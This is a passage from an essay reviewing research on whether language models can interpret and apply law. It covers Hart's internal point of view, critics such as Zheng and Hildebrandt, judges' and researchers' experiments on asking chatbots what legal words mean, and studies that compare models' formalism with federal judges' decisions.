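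The second premise depends on how much acceptance requires. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that many readers take Hart to require too much. Accepting a rule means being disposed to conform to it, to criticise people who break it, to treat such criticism as legitimate and to express it in words such as "ought" and "wrong". It does not require believing that the rule is morally right. Any motive will do, so a judge who applies the law simply to collect her salary still takes the internal point of view.

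This reading weakens the premise. A model that applies the deposit statute, objects when a draft misapplies it and corrects itself when someone points out a mistake shows much of the behaviour on Shapiro's list. However, it may lack the *standing* disposition. The judge would apply an amended statute because she accepts that the legislature may amend it, whereas a model might apply an invented one because a user typed it in. This difference is serious, but it is one of behaviour, so better training could reduce it.

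At least some legal work can be done without accepting the law as a guide to one's own conduct. An English lawyer, for example, can reason excellently about what French law requires without accepting it in this way. A model that advises a judge is in a similar position. It has to get the law right, but it doesn't have to accept the law, because the judge can do that.

The premise is more plausible when the model itself decides. Hart thought that ordinary people could all take an external view of the law, without accepting its rules, but that a legal system exists only if its officials accept them. If models replaced many of those officials, someone would have to explain whose acceptance kept the system in existence, even if every ruling were correct.

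### The category-error argument

Huan Zheng (2026), in *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice*, argues more broadly that the project of making law computable rests on a category error, meaning that it treats law as the wrong kind of thing. Zheng draws on themes from Hart, Dworkin and the realists to argue that law is an open system, which depends on the purposes behind its words, on moral commitment and on social context. AI systems, Zheng says, work either by rigid rules or by imitating probable text. Zheng concludes that neither kind of system is compatible with legal reasoning, so better engineering will not help.

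The argument works well against hand-written rules. The British nationality program, for example, could not interpret "good character" and had to ask the user. Samuel (2023) similarly concludes in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?* that some research on AI and law rests on old, discredited ideas of what legal knowledge is.

The argument is weaker against language models, because people write down a great deal about purpose and context. The appeal court in the sofa case, for example, stated the purpose of its ruling, and a model can use that statement in assessing whether the ruling covers a desk. Changes in the world are also less of a barrier than the argument suggests. Suppose working from home has become common since the sofa ruling, so that a desk chair is now as normal in a flat as a sofa. A model whose training ended before this change would lack that information, as would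 a judge who had spent those years abroad, but the tenant's lawyer could give it to both.

Older evidence suggests that law poses no special barrier to computation. Franklin (2012), in *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, reviewed fifty years of attempts and found that the obstacles to formalising legal reasoning were the same ones that make common sense hard to formalise. If he was right, a system that gets better at common sense should also get better at law. We would not expect that improvement if legal reasoning were not the kind of thing that can be computed.

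The point about moral commitment is the strongest part of the argument. A model can describe the values that justify a body of law, as Dworkin's judge must, without holding them. But this repeats the argument about acceptance and has the same limits. Huan Zheng also treats the fabrications of language models as a failure of the "communicative engagement" that democratic legitimacy requires, rather than of technical performance. That claim is about who should judge, because a machine could reason well and still not meet this requirement.

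### A test with Supreme Court opinions

If language models could not grasp purpose and commitment at all, they should be bad at recognising them in what judges write. In October 2026, Zheng, Lee and colleagues tested this on US Supreme Court decisions in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*. They collected 489 cases from 2005 to 2025, each with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent, and used 110 of them for testing.

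With a law professor's help, researchers wrote fourteen questions about an opinion's outlook, such as whether it follows the text of a law or the purpose behind it, and whether it applies rules strictly or considers consequences. Each question has two opposing answers and a third for "unknown or hard to say". Three annotators with training in legal theory answered all fourteen questions for each of the 220 test opinions, which produced 9,240 labels. On average, two annotators picked the same label 69% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.47, a level usually called moderate.

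Ten models then answered the same questions. On the five questions where the annotators agreed most, the annotators matched each other 76% to 81% of the time, and the models matched the annotators 75% to 79% of the time. On whether the law should treat everyone identically or correct for disadvantage, the annotators agreed with each other only 51% of the time, and the models agreed with them 48% of the time. The models chose "hard to say" more often where the annotators were split. The models therefore identified these outlooks about as consistently as the annotators did, but this is a modest standard because there were only three annotators, two of them still students.

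The second task was to predict a particular judge's answer to the main legal question in a case. The model received the facts, the question and a profile of the judge's outlook, which a model had compiled from her earlier opinions. The input omitted her name and whether she was in the majority. Since the majority and the dissent always gave opposite answers, a model without a profile had to score exactly 50% across the two.

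| | Majority opinions | Dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, no profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of ten models, with profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (best), with profile | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (weakest), with profile | 82.7% | 20.3% | 51.5% |

Shuyuan Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have strong potential to apply legal philosophy as legal professionals do. The first row of the table is a reason for caution, because the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time without a profile, while always choosing the more common answer would have matched it only 57% of the time. The researchers attribute this mostly to recall. A model that has memorized a case may also have memorized which kinds of judge dissented, so it could use a profile to identify the kind of judge and give the right answer without reasoning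 from the judge's philosophy to the result.

The researchers partly addressed this by removing the question closest to party politics, and the models still gained about 10 points. But the other thirteen answers probably contain some of the same information, since a judge's views on government power or minority rights often correlate with her politics. Shuyuan Zheng and colleagues suggest testing the models on unfamiliar cases and invented profiles, which would be much more informative. Even with a profile, only two of the ten models predicted more than half of the dissents correctly.

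The first task gives better evidence against the category-error argument, because a model cannot label the outlook of an opinion just by remembering who won. But it does not answer the argument about acceptance. Describing what judges are committed to is an observer's task, which Hart himself did as a theorist, and a model can do it well without being committed to anything.

### Law that people can contest

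In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who led the COHUBICOL project, argues that legal texts use words with an open texture, such as "reasonable", so that people can always dispute how an official reads them. Anyone who proposes a reading must therefore give reasons for it, and an independent court, rather than the legislature or the administration, makes the final decision. Hildebrandt considers this chance to contest a reading part of the rule of law itself. Computer code removes it, because a programmer has to fix the meaning of each term before any dispute arises. She concludes that if computation replaces interpretation, people no longer have law in the same sense.

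She adds that developers cannot train a system on future data, so they must assume that future cases will resemble past ones. People also change their behaviour once they know how a system responds. If landlords learned that a model excuses chair marks unless the lease mentions a mat, they would start mentioning mats in their leases, and the mention of a mat would no longer indicate what it did in the cases the model learned from.

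*Code-Driven Law* is mainly about rules written in code, such as a system that stops someone's benefits when a fraud score passes a threshold. Its argument applies less well to language models, which can work with ambiguous wording and can argue for the tenant in one answer and the landlord in the next. That could make it easier to contest a decision, especially for someone without a lawyer. Hildebrandt does not reject AI outright. In *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2017), she expected machine learning to predict the content of the law far better than earlier systems based on logic. A review in Jotwell quotes her view that it may contribute to better informed legal reasoning "if done well", and notes her worry that lawyers who lose their skills will be unable to check the output.

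The argument is strongest when it sets a condition on how courts use a model. If the judge discloses a model's advice, the tenant can challenge it like any other argument. But if the landlord's lawyer, the judge and the appeal court all consult the same model, she may have the formal right to object and still face the same reading at each stage. Hildebrandt raises a version of this problem when she asks what happens if courts use the same software as the public prosecutor. The problem would remain even if the model's reading were good.

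### Ability and authority

The power to decide a case is separate from the ability to reason about it, but people often confuse the two when they argue about language models. If two neighbours agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, the result may bind them even though a coin cannot reason. A lawyer who sends them an opinion on the dispute cannot bind them, even if the opinion is correct.

None of the critics' arguments establishes that a system trained on text must fail at law. They identify things it might do badly, such as holding to valid law when a user suggests otherwise or choosing which similarity between two cases matters, and experiments can measure how well it does them. Such experiments settle much less about whether the system should have legal authority. Rinker accepts that AI may one day follow rules more faithfully than lawyers do, but argues that this would not give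 it "the right to govern". He holds his fellow lawyers to the same standard, since passing the bar exam gives nobody the right to make policy. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, observes that people accept an operation as surgery whether a human or a robot performs it, but that law may owe its authority to human deliberation, so a perfect copy of legal reasoning could still fall short of law.

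The New Digest's natural-law essay *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* argues that a law written with AI can be valid even if the AI cannot reason, since pens and paper cannot reason either and nobody thinks this invalidates the laws people write with them. The comparison holds when a judge has already decided the case and uses a model to write up her decision, but not when the model determines the outcome, because a pen has no influence on whether the tenant gets her $900.

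## Asking a model what legal words mean

A judge who would never let a model decide the deposit dispute might still ask one what "ordinary wear" means. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) gave this practice its name and made an influential case for it. The paper is about contracts, where a court has to work out what the parties meant, often years later and from poor evidence.

### Arbel and Hoffman's method

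Courts read contracts in two main ways. Textualists keep to the words on the page, which is cheaper and more certain. Contextualists also consider letters, negotiations and other evidence, which may be fairer but costs more and leaves more room for bias. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a language model offers a middle path, because it can cheaply process a whole contract and some of the surrounding evidence.

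The paper opens with a dispute over insurance after Hurricane Katrina. Policies in New Orleans excluded damage from "flood", and tens of billions of dollars depended on whether the word covered water that human negligence had let through the levees. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, and held that the word covers any inundation, whatever its cause. Critics accused the court of misreading the dictionaries and siding with business.

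Arbel and Hoffman used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or phrases. The numbers work like coordinates, and phrases with related meanings tend to lie close together. Using ten models, Arbel and Hoffman measured how far the policy's exclusion clause lay from natural and human causes of flooding, and from unrelated phrases such as "tears of joy" as a check. The distances for natural and human causes were mixed together, which they took as cheap, objective support for the court's reading. They also said that a judge must still decide whether the words are close enough, and that the tools for querying models need refinement and validation.

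### A trampoline and a robbery

Kevin Newsom, a textualist judge on a US federal appeals court, tried the idea in two cases in 2024. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, a man faced a claim that he had negligently installed an in-ground trampoline. His insurance covered liability arising from "landscaping". Harvard Law School reports that Newsom later told a panel he had consulted dictionaries but could not tell from them what makes something landscaping.

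Newsom had a law clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer described changing the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included planting trees and installing paths and fences. Newsom thought this matched how people use the word. Asked next whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, both ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered yes.

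The court decided the case without ruling on the word. Newsom described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and concluded that models could be one tool among several for finding ordinary meaning. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) lists the advantages he saw: models learn from everyday language in many kinds of sources, anyone can use them, and they are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least when a judge documents her queries.

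In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier, took the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if anyone "was physically restrained" during a robbery. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The thirty answers varied in wording, but their common core was that restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. His dictionaries had given similar definitions, and he wrote that he was perhaps more convinced than before that models had something to contribute. By that definition the cashier was probably not restrained, but the court applied the longer sentence and Newsom concurred.

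Judges elsewhere have gone further, and *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from Colombia, India and Pakistan. Judges have also asked chatbots about things other than the meaning of words. In Washington, DC, Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it harms a dog to sit in a car for eighty minutes when it is 98 degrees Fahrenheit outside, and used the answer as a sign of what people commonly know.

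### One clause, several answers

The law professors James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein repeated several of these experiments for *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that the method has two gaps. The reliability gap is that the answer may change when somebody rewords the question or uses a different model. The epistemic gap is that even consistent answers may not measure what the words mean. In the same way, a large, careful survey of the public could give very consistent answers about the temperature of the sun without being good evidence of that temperature.

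Their main example is a Florida divorce. The Famiglios had a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of their marriage up to "the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". The wife filed a petition, withdrew it, and filed another several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which date counted.

Arbel and Hoffman had given the agreement to davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the first or second filing determined the number of full years. They then checked how likely the model considered each word to fill the blank in "The ___ filing would determine the number of full years of marriage." It gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. They concluded that this gives a court a better idea of what the parties probably meant, if they were using English in the ordinary way.

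OpenAI has since withdrawn davinci-003. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to the replacement OpenAI recommended, its output favored "first" by more than 2 to 1, even though neither the agreement nor the English language had changed.

The wording of the reply mattered as much as the choice of model. A model generates each word based on the words before it. GPT-3.5 was twice as likely to choose "first" as "second" in a reply that referred to "the ___ filing", but five times as likely to choose "second" in one that referred to "the date of the ___ filing", though both replies would answer the same legal question. A probability of 94.72% therefore applies to a word in one particular sentence and does not measure the share of English speakers who would read the agreement that way. Arbel and Hoffman had themselves warned against taking the figures literally, since a reply could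 also begin "The first filing would not control".

Making the question multiple choice removes the problem of phrasing, but it introduces another one.

| Model | Form of the question | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | "The ___ filing" | "second", about 139 to 1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | "The ___ filing" | "first", more than 2 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | "The date of the ___ filing" | "second", 5 to 1 |
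| GPT-3.5 | Options: A "first", B "second" | "first", 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | Options: A "second", B "first" | "second", 91% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Options: A "first", B "second" | "second", 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Options: A "second", B "first" | "second", 100% |

GPT-3.5 chose whichever answer was labelled option A. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, chose "second" in either position. This result, reported only in a footnote, suggests that the bias towards option A came from weaker models and was not inherent in the method. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o also seemed less sensitive to the order, though they often declined to pick an option. The spouses' names should have had no effect, but they changed how readily GPT-4-turbo committed to an answer. When the researchers swapped the names, the share of its replies that immediately chose the later filing rose from 18% to 49%.

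The trampoline answer was also unstable. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions 1,000 times. It answered yes 12% of the time, no 8% of the time, and noncommittally the rest. When they typed the questions casually, starting with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered yes 7% of the time and no 42% of the time. Even with Newsom's wording, differences in the model's definition that a judge would hardly notice affected its next answer. When the definition's list of examples ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as landscaping as to exclude it. Stein has put the possible replies online so that readers can follow the branches.

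The three professors reran the flood study with the same models and phrases but varied two technical choices: the point from which to measure distances, and how to put the results of ten models on one scale. Each of the four combinations produced a different result. When they changed both choices, the natural and human causes separated, which reverses the original finding. Arbel and Hoffman's choices were reasonable, as their critics accept, but so were the alternatives, and a judge would have no principled way to choose among them.

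### Larger and later tests

All the models in the table are old. The newest one that Grimmelmann and colleagues tried, GPT-4o, came out in 2024. Several other researchers have tested the same weakness on a larger scale.

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had earlier written that language models "hold considerable promise" for answering legal questions objectively, but his 2025 paper *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* is much less hopeful. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and compared the models' answers. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he found the models unreliable when the wording changed, in ways that depended on the model, its training and how he processed its output. A machine-made paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning, though, so a different answer might be correct. *Not ready for the bench* therefore used tightly controlled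 rewordings and more scenarios. It still found that language models' legal interpretations were unstable and differed from human judgments.

Carissa Chen, an economics and law student, tested whether a model could pass as the "ordinary reader" whom textualists have in mind. She put 100 interpretive questions from past disputes to 16 commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School reports that the answers changed over time and when she added irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected whether it called a tomato a vegetable. Chen concluded that the models could not pass as ordinary readers.

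Her tomato example is persuasive because no sensible reader would change their mind for that reason. The comparison over time is weaker. Chen argues that a person would probably give the same answer six months later, which is plausible for tomatoes but less so for a borderline case such as the trampoline. The law school's account also omits how often the answers changed, and a model that changes its answers to 3 questions in 100 is very different from one that changes 60.

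However, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers' scoring methods may exaggerate how sensitive models are to wording. When they had a language model grade the answers, performance varied much less from one prompt to another. They were not studying law, but their criticism may apply to the Famiglio experiment, which measured the probability of a single word. It is a weaker explanation for the trampoline results, which came from counting complete answers.

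These experiments all predate the models released in 2026, so they do not show how often a current model would change its answer. Repeating the Famiglio experiment would be easy, but a recent model might answer consistently only because it remembers the Florida ruling, which is public. An invented agreement with the same ambiguity would be a better test.

### Why the answer might count as evidence

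Even if a current model gave the same answer however the question was worded, a court would still need a reason to treat that answer as evidence of ordinary meaning. Newsom's main reason is that models are trained on an enormous number of examples of people using words. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, thinks consulting a model on ordinary meaning should be about as controversial as consulting GPS on directions.

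Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that training on huge amounts of text makes it plausible that a model has learned how people use "landscaping", but somebody has to check whether its answer about trampolines reflects that knowledge or something else in the prompt. This argument is stronger than their comparison to a calculator, which they say would learn nothing about English if someone typed the entire internet into it. The comparison is unfair because training changes a language model, while typing does not change a calculator.

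Waldon and colleagues, a team of linguists, computer scientists and a law professor, reject four beliefs about chatbots as myths: that the training data reflects natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that chatbots can accurately summarise their own training data, and that they are less biased than traditional tools.

A survey researcher chooses the respondents, asks each of them the same question and counts the answers. With a commercial chatbot, nobody outside the company knows exactly whose writing went into it or in what proportions. The legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert add that much of the human feedback used to tune the models comes from people who are not native English speakers, with unpredictable effects. They also point out that asking a model the same question repeatedly is like questioning one person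 repeatedly, so it does not show how opinion varies across a population. Newsom's thirty answers in *Deleon* therefore came from something closer to three respondents than thirty. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models. Dictionary publishers have commercial interests too, but anyone can compare their published definitions.

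Measured probabilities need an independent standard, even though they look more scientific. In one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, ChatGPT wrote that policyholders would expect an insurance policy to cover a burglary, and gave its confidence as 90%. The model predicted that number as text, just as it predicted the words around it. When asked to complete "Rating = __ / 100" with no other information, GPT-3.5 gave 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60 about half the time.

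A model's answers about what words mean can be checked against a survey. In 2020 the law professor Kevin Tobia published the answers of 2,800 English speakers to questions such as whether a bicycle or an ambulance is a vehicle. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams then tried four ways of putting such questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three of them gave results that differed significantly from the survey. But Pruss and Allen note that both direct questions and embeddings can produce results that correlate with it. These findings are compatible because a model could rate a bus as more clearly a vehicle than a bicycle, as people do, and still be far off about how many people would call a bicycle a vehicle. That error would matter in court because judges usually need help with borderline cases like the bicycle.

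Another argument relies on the quality of the output. Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs from 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the Court's result in 27. In the other ten, he often found Claude more persuasive than the Court. He may be right, but he can no longer use the Court's decisions to show that Claude is accurate, because he has put his own judgment above them. Newsom's experiments have a milder version of this problem. He said he did not want to accept a definition merely because it matched what he already believed, and he was reassured by the consistency of the answers. But a judge can still accept consistent answers merely because they match her expectations. The check would be more convincing if he had said beforehand what he would do if the models disagreed with him.

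The remaining argument is that models would make the law more predictable. If courts used a cheap, widely available model, people could ask it the same question before signing a contract or going to court. To get the court's answer, though, they would need to know which model, wording and settings the court would use. Parties could agree on these in the contract, but many of the details depend on the dispute. If the Famiglios' lawyers had foreseen a withdrawn petition, they could have written down which date counted. The chosen model may also be discontinued before a dispute arises, as davinci-003 was. And predictability is not enough to make a method legitimate, since a rule that always favoured the party with the longer name would also be predictable.

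### Dictionaries and judges are unreliable too

Defenders of asking a model can fairly point out that the alternatives have flaws too. Judges can choose the dictionary that suits them, and Newsom complains that they rarely explain the choice. Pruss and Allen, who oppose generative interpretation, describe a 2022 case in which a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport. The mandate rested on a power over "sanitation". The judge found two meanings in dictionaries, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and decided that the law used the first, which excluded masks. She also searched a large collection of texts and reported that this sense was more common. Choi and another group of researchers did their own analyses and reached the opposite conclusion.

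This reply exposes a real weakness in the critics' evidence. The Famiglio and Snell experiments show that models vary, but not that judges with dictionaries vary less. To test that, researchers would have to give the same clauses to a group of judges and count the disagreements. Arbel and Hoffman claim that their method is good enough for many cases in which courts now use methods that cost more and are arguably less certain. A tenant suing for $900, for example, won't commission a survey on the meaning of "ordinary wear", so the realistic alternative to a model is one judge's intuition.

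However, if one side uses dictionaries selectively, the other can open another dictionary. A judge who rewords a prompt until she likes the answer may leave no trace, and may not realise she has done it. Waldon and colleagues tried to make chatbots give biased answers about ordinary meaning, and found that extremely subtle changes in a prompt could reverse the result. If judges use models at all, the team wants them to choose open models, record the settings, try several models and prompts, check specific claims independently and consult experts. These precautions would narrow the reliability gap, but they would also use up some of the savings that made the method attractive.

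Newsom also told the Harvard panel that judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the question the case presents, although his second query in *Snell* came close to that. The experiments give this limit some support. GPT-3.5's definitions of "landscaping" were much alike, as were the definitions of "physically restrained" in *Deleon*, while the answers on whether a trampoline was landscaping kept changing. Joel Erickson, who helped Chen design her study, agrees that researchers should test the more general questions, but he expects to find the same inconsistency there. A stable definition may also be little help, because deciding whether a trampoline serves an "aesthetic or practical" purpose in a garden is hardly easier than deciding whether it is landscaping.

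Alana Frederick, the clerk who worked with Newsom on *Snell*, defends models for being prediction engines, the feature that critics dislike. She argues that a textualist wants to predict how people would understand a text, and that a model trained on good experimental data about human readers could do this well. Such a model would help close the epistemic gap, but it is different from the chatbots judges now use, and somebody would have to build and test it.

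### If the model were right about the public

Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could match public opinion closely, this would not settle what the law requires. In Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park, suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of people would call a baby stroller a vehicle. Someone must still decide whether common usage should matter more than the purpose of the ban. In their view, that choice involves values, and crowdsourcing the meaning of a statute does not make the result democratic.

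This argument counts equally against surveys, and to some extent against textualism itself. A textualist could reply that people should be able to rely on the law as they would naturally read it. That is also a value, so the case for using the model depends on the case for textualism. A judge who thinks the purpose of the deposit statute should decide what counts as "ordinary wear" has less reason to care how the public uses the phrase, even if a model could predict that usage perfectly.

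The same problem is more obvious with constitutions, whose words are often broad and old. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Andrew Coan and Harry Surden conclude that using a model to interpret a constitution raises "substantially the same theoretical issues that confront human interpreters". The US Constitution, for instance, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and judges disagree about whether to apply those words as readers understood them in the eighteenth century or by today's standards. A model's skill with English does not resolve that disagreement. If the judge does not tell the model which approach to take, it will follow one that she has not chosen.

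Coan and Surden also see a benefit in judges asking models for several perspectives. The critics largely agree. Waldon and colleagues reject direct questions about what a legal term means, but they suggest using a model as a "dialectical" partner to find arguments the judge has missed. Grimmelmann and colleagues likewise see value in asking for the best case against a conclusion. A judge inclined to rule for the landlord could ask for the strongest argument that chair marks are ordinary wear. The answer might be that "ordinary" refers to how people normally use a home, not to how much damage results. She could check this against the statute and the sofa ruling, and ask both lawyers to respond. It matters much less whether other prompts would have produced the same answer, because she is not treating it as evidence of what the words mean.

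## Applying rules to facts: models compared with judges

After deciding what a rule means, a judge has to apply it to the facts. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School tested language models at this, using two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. In both experiments, the models followed the law more strictly than the judges did. Whether that makes the models better at judging depends on why the judges departed from the law.

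### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with minor changes. Each judge spent 55 minutes on the case. The invented briefs focused on one easily understood legal question.

The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a precedent, and whether the case papers described the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. The description had no bearing on the legal question. This 2 × 2 design produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one.

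If judges decide by applying rules, the precedent should affect their decisions and the description of the defendant should not. Law professors surveyed expected the precedent to matter more. But the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

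In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result with judges. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist judge. They reworded the prompt to make it decide more like a judge, but this did not work. Law students in the same experiment had responded much as GPT-4o did.

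The experiment had about eight judges for each version, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the judges may have given the precedent some weight. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a lawyer could as easily criticise GPT-4o for relying on it too much as the judges for relying on it too little.

### Which state's law governs a car accident

The other experiment compares a rule with a standard. When people from one American state have a car accident in another, a court must first choose which state's law to apply. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

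Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an invented accident case and told each to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people involved lived in the other. They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all. The choice of law affected how much the plaintiff could recover, because one state capped damages.

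*Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran's follow-up, put the same problem to GPT-5.

| | Wyoming court | South Dakota court |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of law | Rule | Standard |
| Answer counted as correct | Law of the state where the accident happened | Law of the state where both parties lived |
| Judges who followed the law | About 77% | Less than 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes, and a few got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

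GPT-5's perfect score covers eight versions of one case. Repeated tests on them do not add new cases, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would choose the wrong law across the range of disputes that reach a court. The judges' experiment had also been public for years before GPT-5 appeared, and the model may have learned the expected answers from the article.

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her. In South Dakota, a shared home state is a strong reason to apply that state's law, but the words "most significant" let a judge weigh it against other connections. The Wyoming figures are safer evidence of error because the law there is a rule that can be stated in one short sentence, and nearly a quarter of the judges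 did not apply it.

### Mistakes or wise departures

Posner and Saran offer two possible readings of their results. One is that the judges made mistakes that the models avoided. The other is that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (*Judge AI*, quoted in Norton and Rapoport), because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

Posner and Saran support the second reading by comparing GPT-4o with the students. They argue that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and few people think students are better judges than professionals, so GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals too. This argument is weak because people prefer experienced judges for many reasons that the experiment didn't test, such as their skill at running a trial or assessing a witness. A student who lacks those skills can still be right about a point of law.

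The war crimes experiment gives little support to the idea that the judges were being wise. If they thought the defendant's character justified a different result, they could have said so in their reasons, but they didn't. It is also uncertain how much sympathy usually matters. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of a sympathy effect in the car accident experiment, which had about twice as many judges. The claim that judges follow sympathy while models follow the law therefore rests mostly on one small experiment.

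The car accident results partly support both readings. Klerman and Spamann noted in an early version of their article that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, which looks like a deliberate departure in favour of an injured person. But they also report that judges who were supposed to apply the "most significant relationship" standard tended to apply the place-of-accident rule, which most American courts used before the 1960s. This looks more like habit or a misunderstanding. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the judges the correct test afterwards and letting them reconsider. Judges who had made a mistake would probably change their decisions, while those who had meant to depart from the law would keep them.

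Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, told her co-author that when the law compels a ruling that would set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She then looks for ways to limit the damage, such as announcing the decision orally instead of writing an opinion, adding a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result, or urging the appeal court to reconsider. Before ruling, she warns the lawyers that they might regret the decision and suggests that they settle. The experiments allowed almost none of this. They also removed appeals and public scrutiny, which Klerman and Spamann think may be a large part of why judges follow the law. The same judges might have followed the Wyoming rule more often in a real case.

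A larger study shows that the models' formalism depends on their instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They collected about 50,000 decisions on six sets of short invented cases in which a rule conflicted with justice. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

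Suppose the deposit statute said that a landlord who misses the 30-day deadline cannot deduct anything, and the tenant's landlord missed it by one day because he was in hospital. A human judge might look for a reading of the statute that excuses him while keeping the deadline meaningful for everyone else. A model that behaved like those in the study would enforce the deadline under one instruction and ignore it under the other. The model could recognise that enforcing the deadline was harsh, but whoever wrote the prompt would have already decided whether that mattered.

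Katz and Zamir found that telling the models to consider sympathy for a party, or asking them to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more so than people. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The weak effect of precedents is surprising, since GPT-4o had followed the precedent closely in the war crimes case. A precedent's influence on a model seems to depend on the case, and one experiment is not enough to establish that models follow precedent in general.

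The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. Consistency is valuable in a court, because two tenants with identical floors should get the same result. But one model can consistently give an answer that another consistently rejects. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The question was about what to do, which contract law often leaves to the parties. If courts with a similar choice all used one model, their rulings would be uniform, but the answer would depend on which model they bought rather than on the law.

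### Posner's three obstacles

In the April 2026 lecture, Posner argued that models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, and gave three reasons.

Posner points out that models cannot reliably explain their own decisions. They write plausible legal arguments, but nobody can tell whether those arguments produced the result. The judges in the war crimes experiment also gave reasons that left out the sympathy that had affected their decisions. Posner's point is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's account of itself, but not by itself a reason to prefer a human judge. Whether the law demands more of a judge's reasons than of other explanations is a separate question.

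Posner also stresses that courts are institutions. Judges work within a hierarchy, deal with courts in other jurisdictions, and respond to political and social pressure. In the experiments, each judge or model decided alone from a fixed set of written materials. Norton's warnings to lawyers and messages to the appeal court show how much judging happens outside such materials, so a model that matches judges on a written problem has not yet matched them at the whole job. This is an objection to replacing judges with models, and it is much weaker when a judge keeps the case and asks a model which state's law applies.

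His remaining reason is that models learn law from what he calls its "official story", the formal reasoning in published judgments, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. They may therefore write like judges without deciding cases as judges do. This would explain why GPT-4o resembled the students, who also learn law largely from published opinions and have not yet had to decide real cases.

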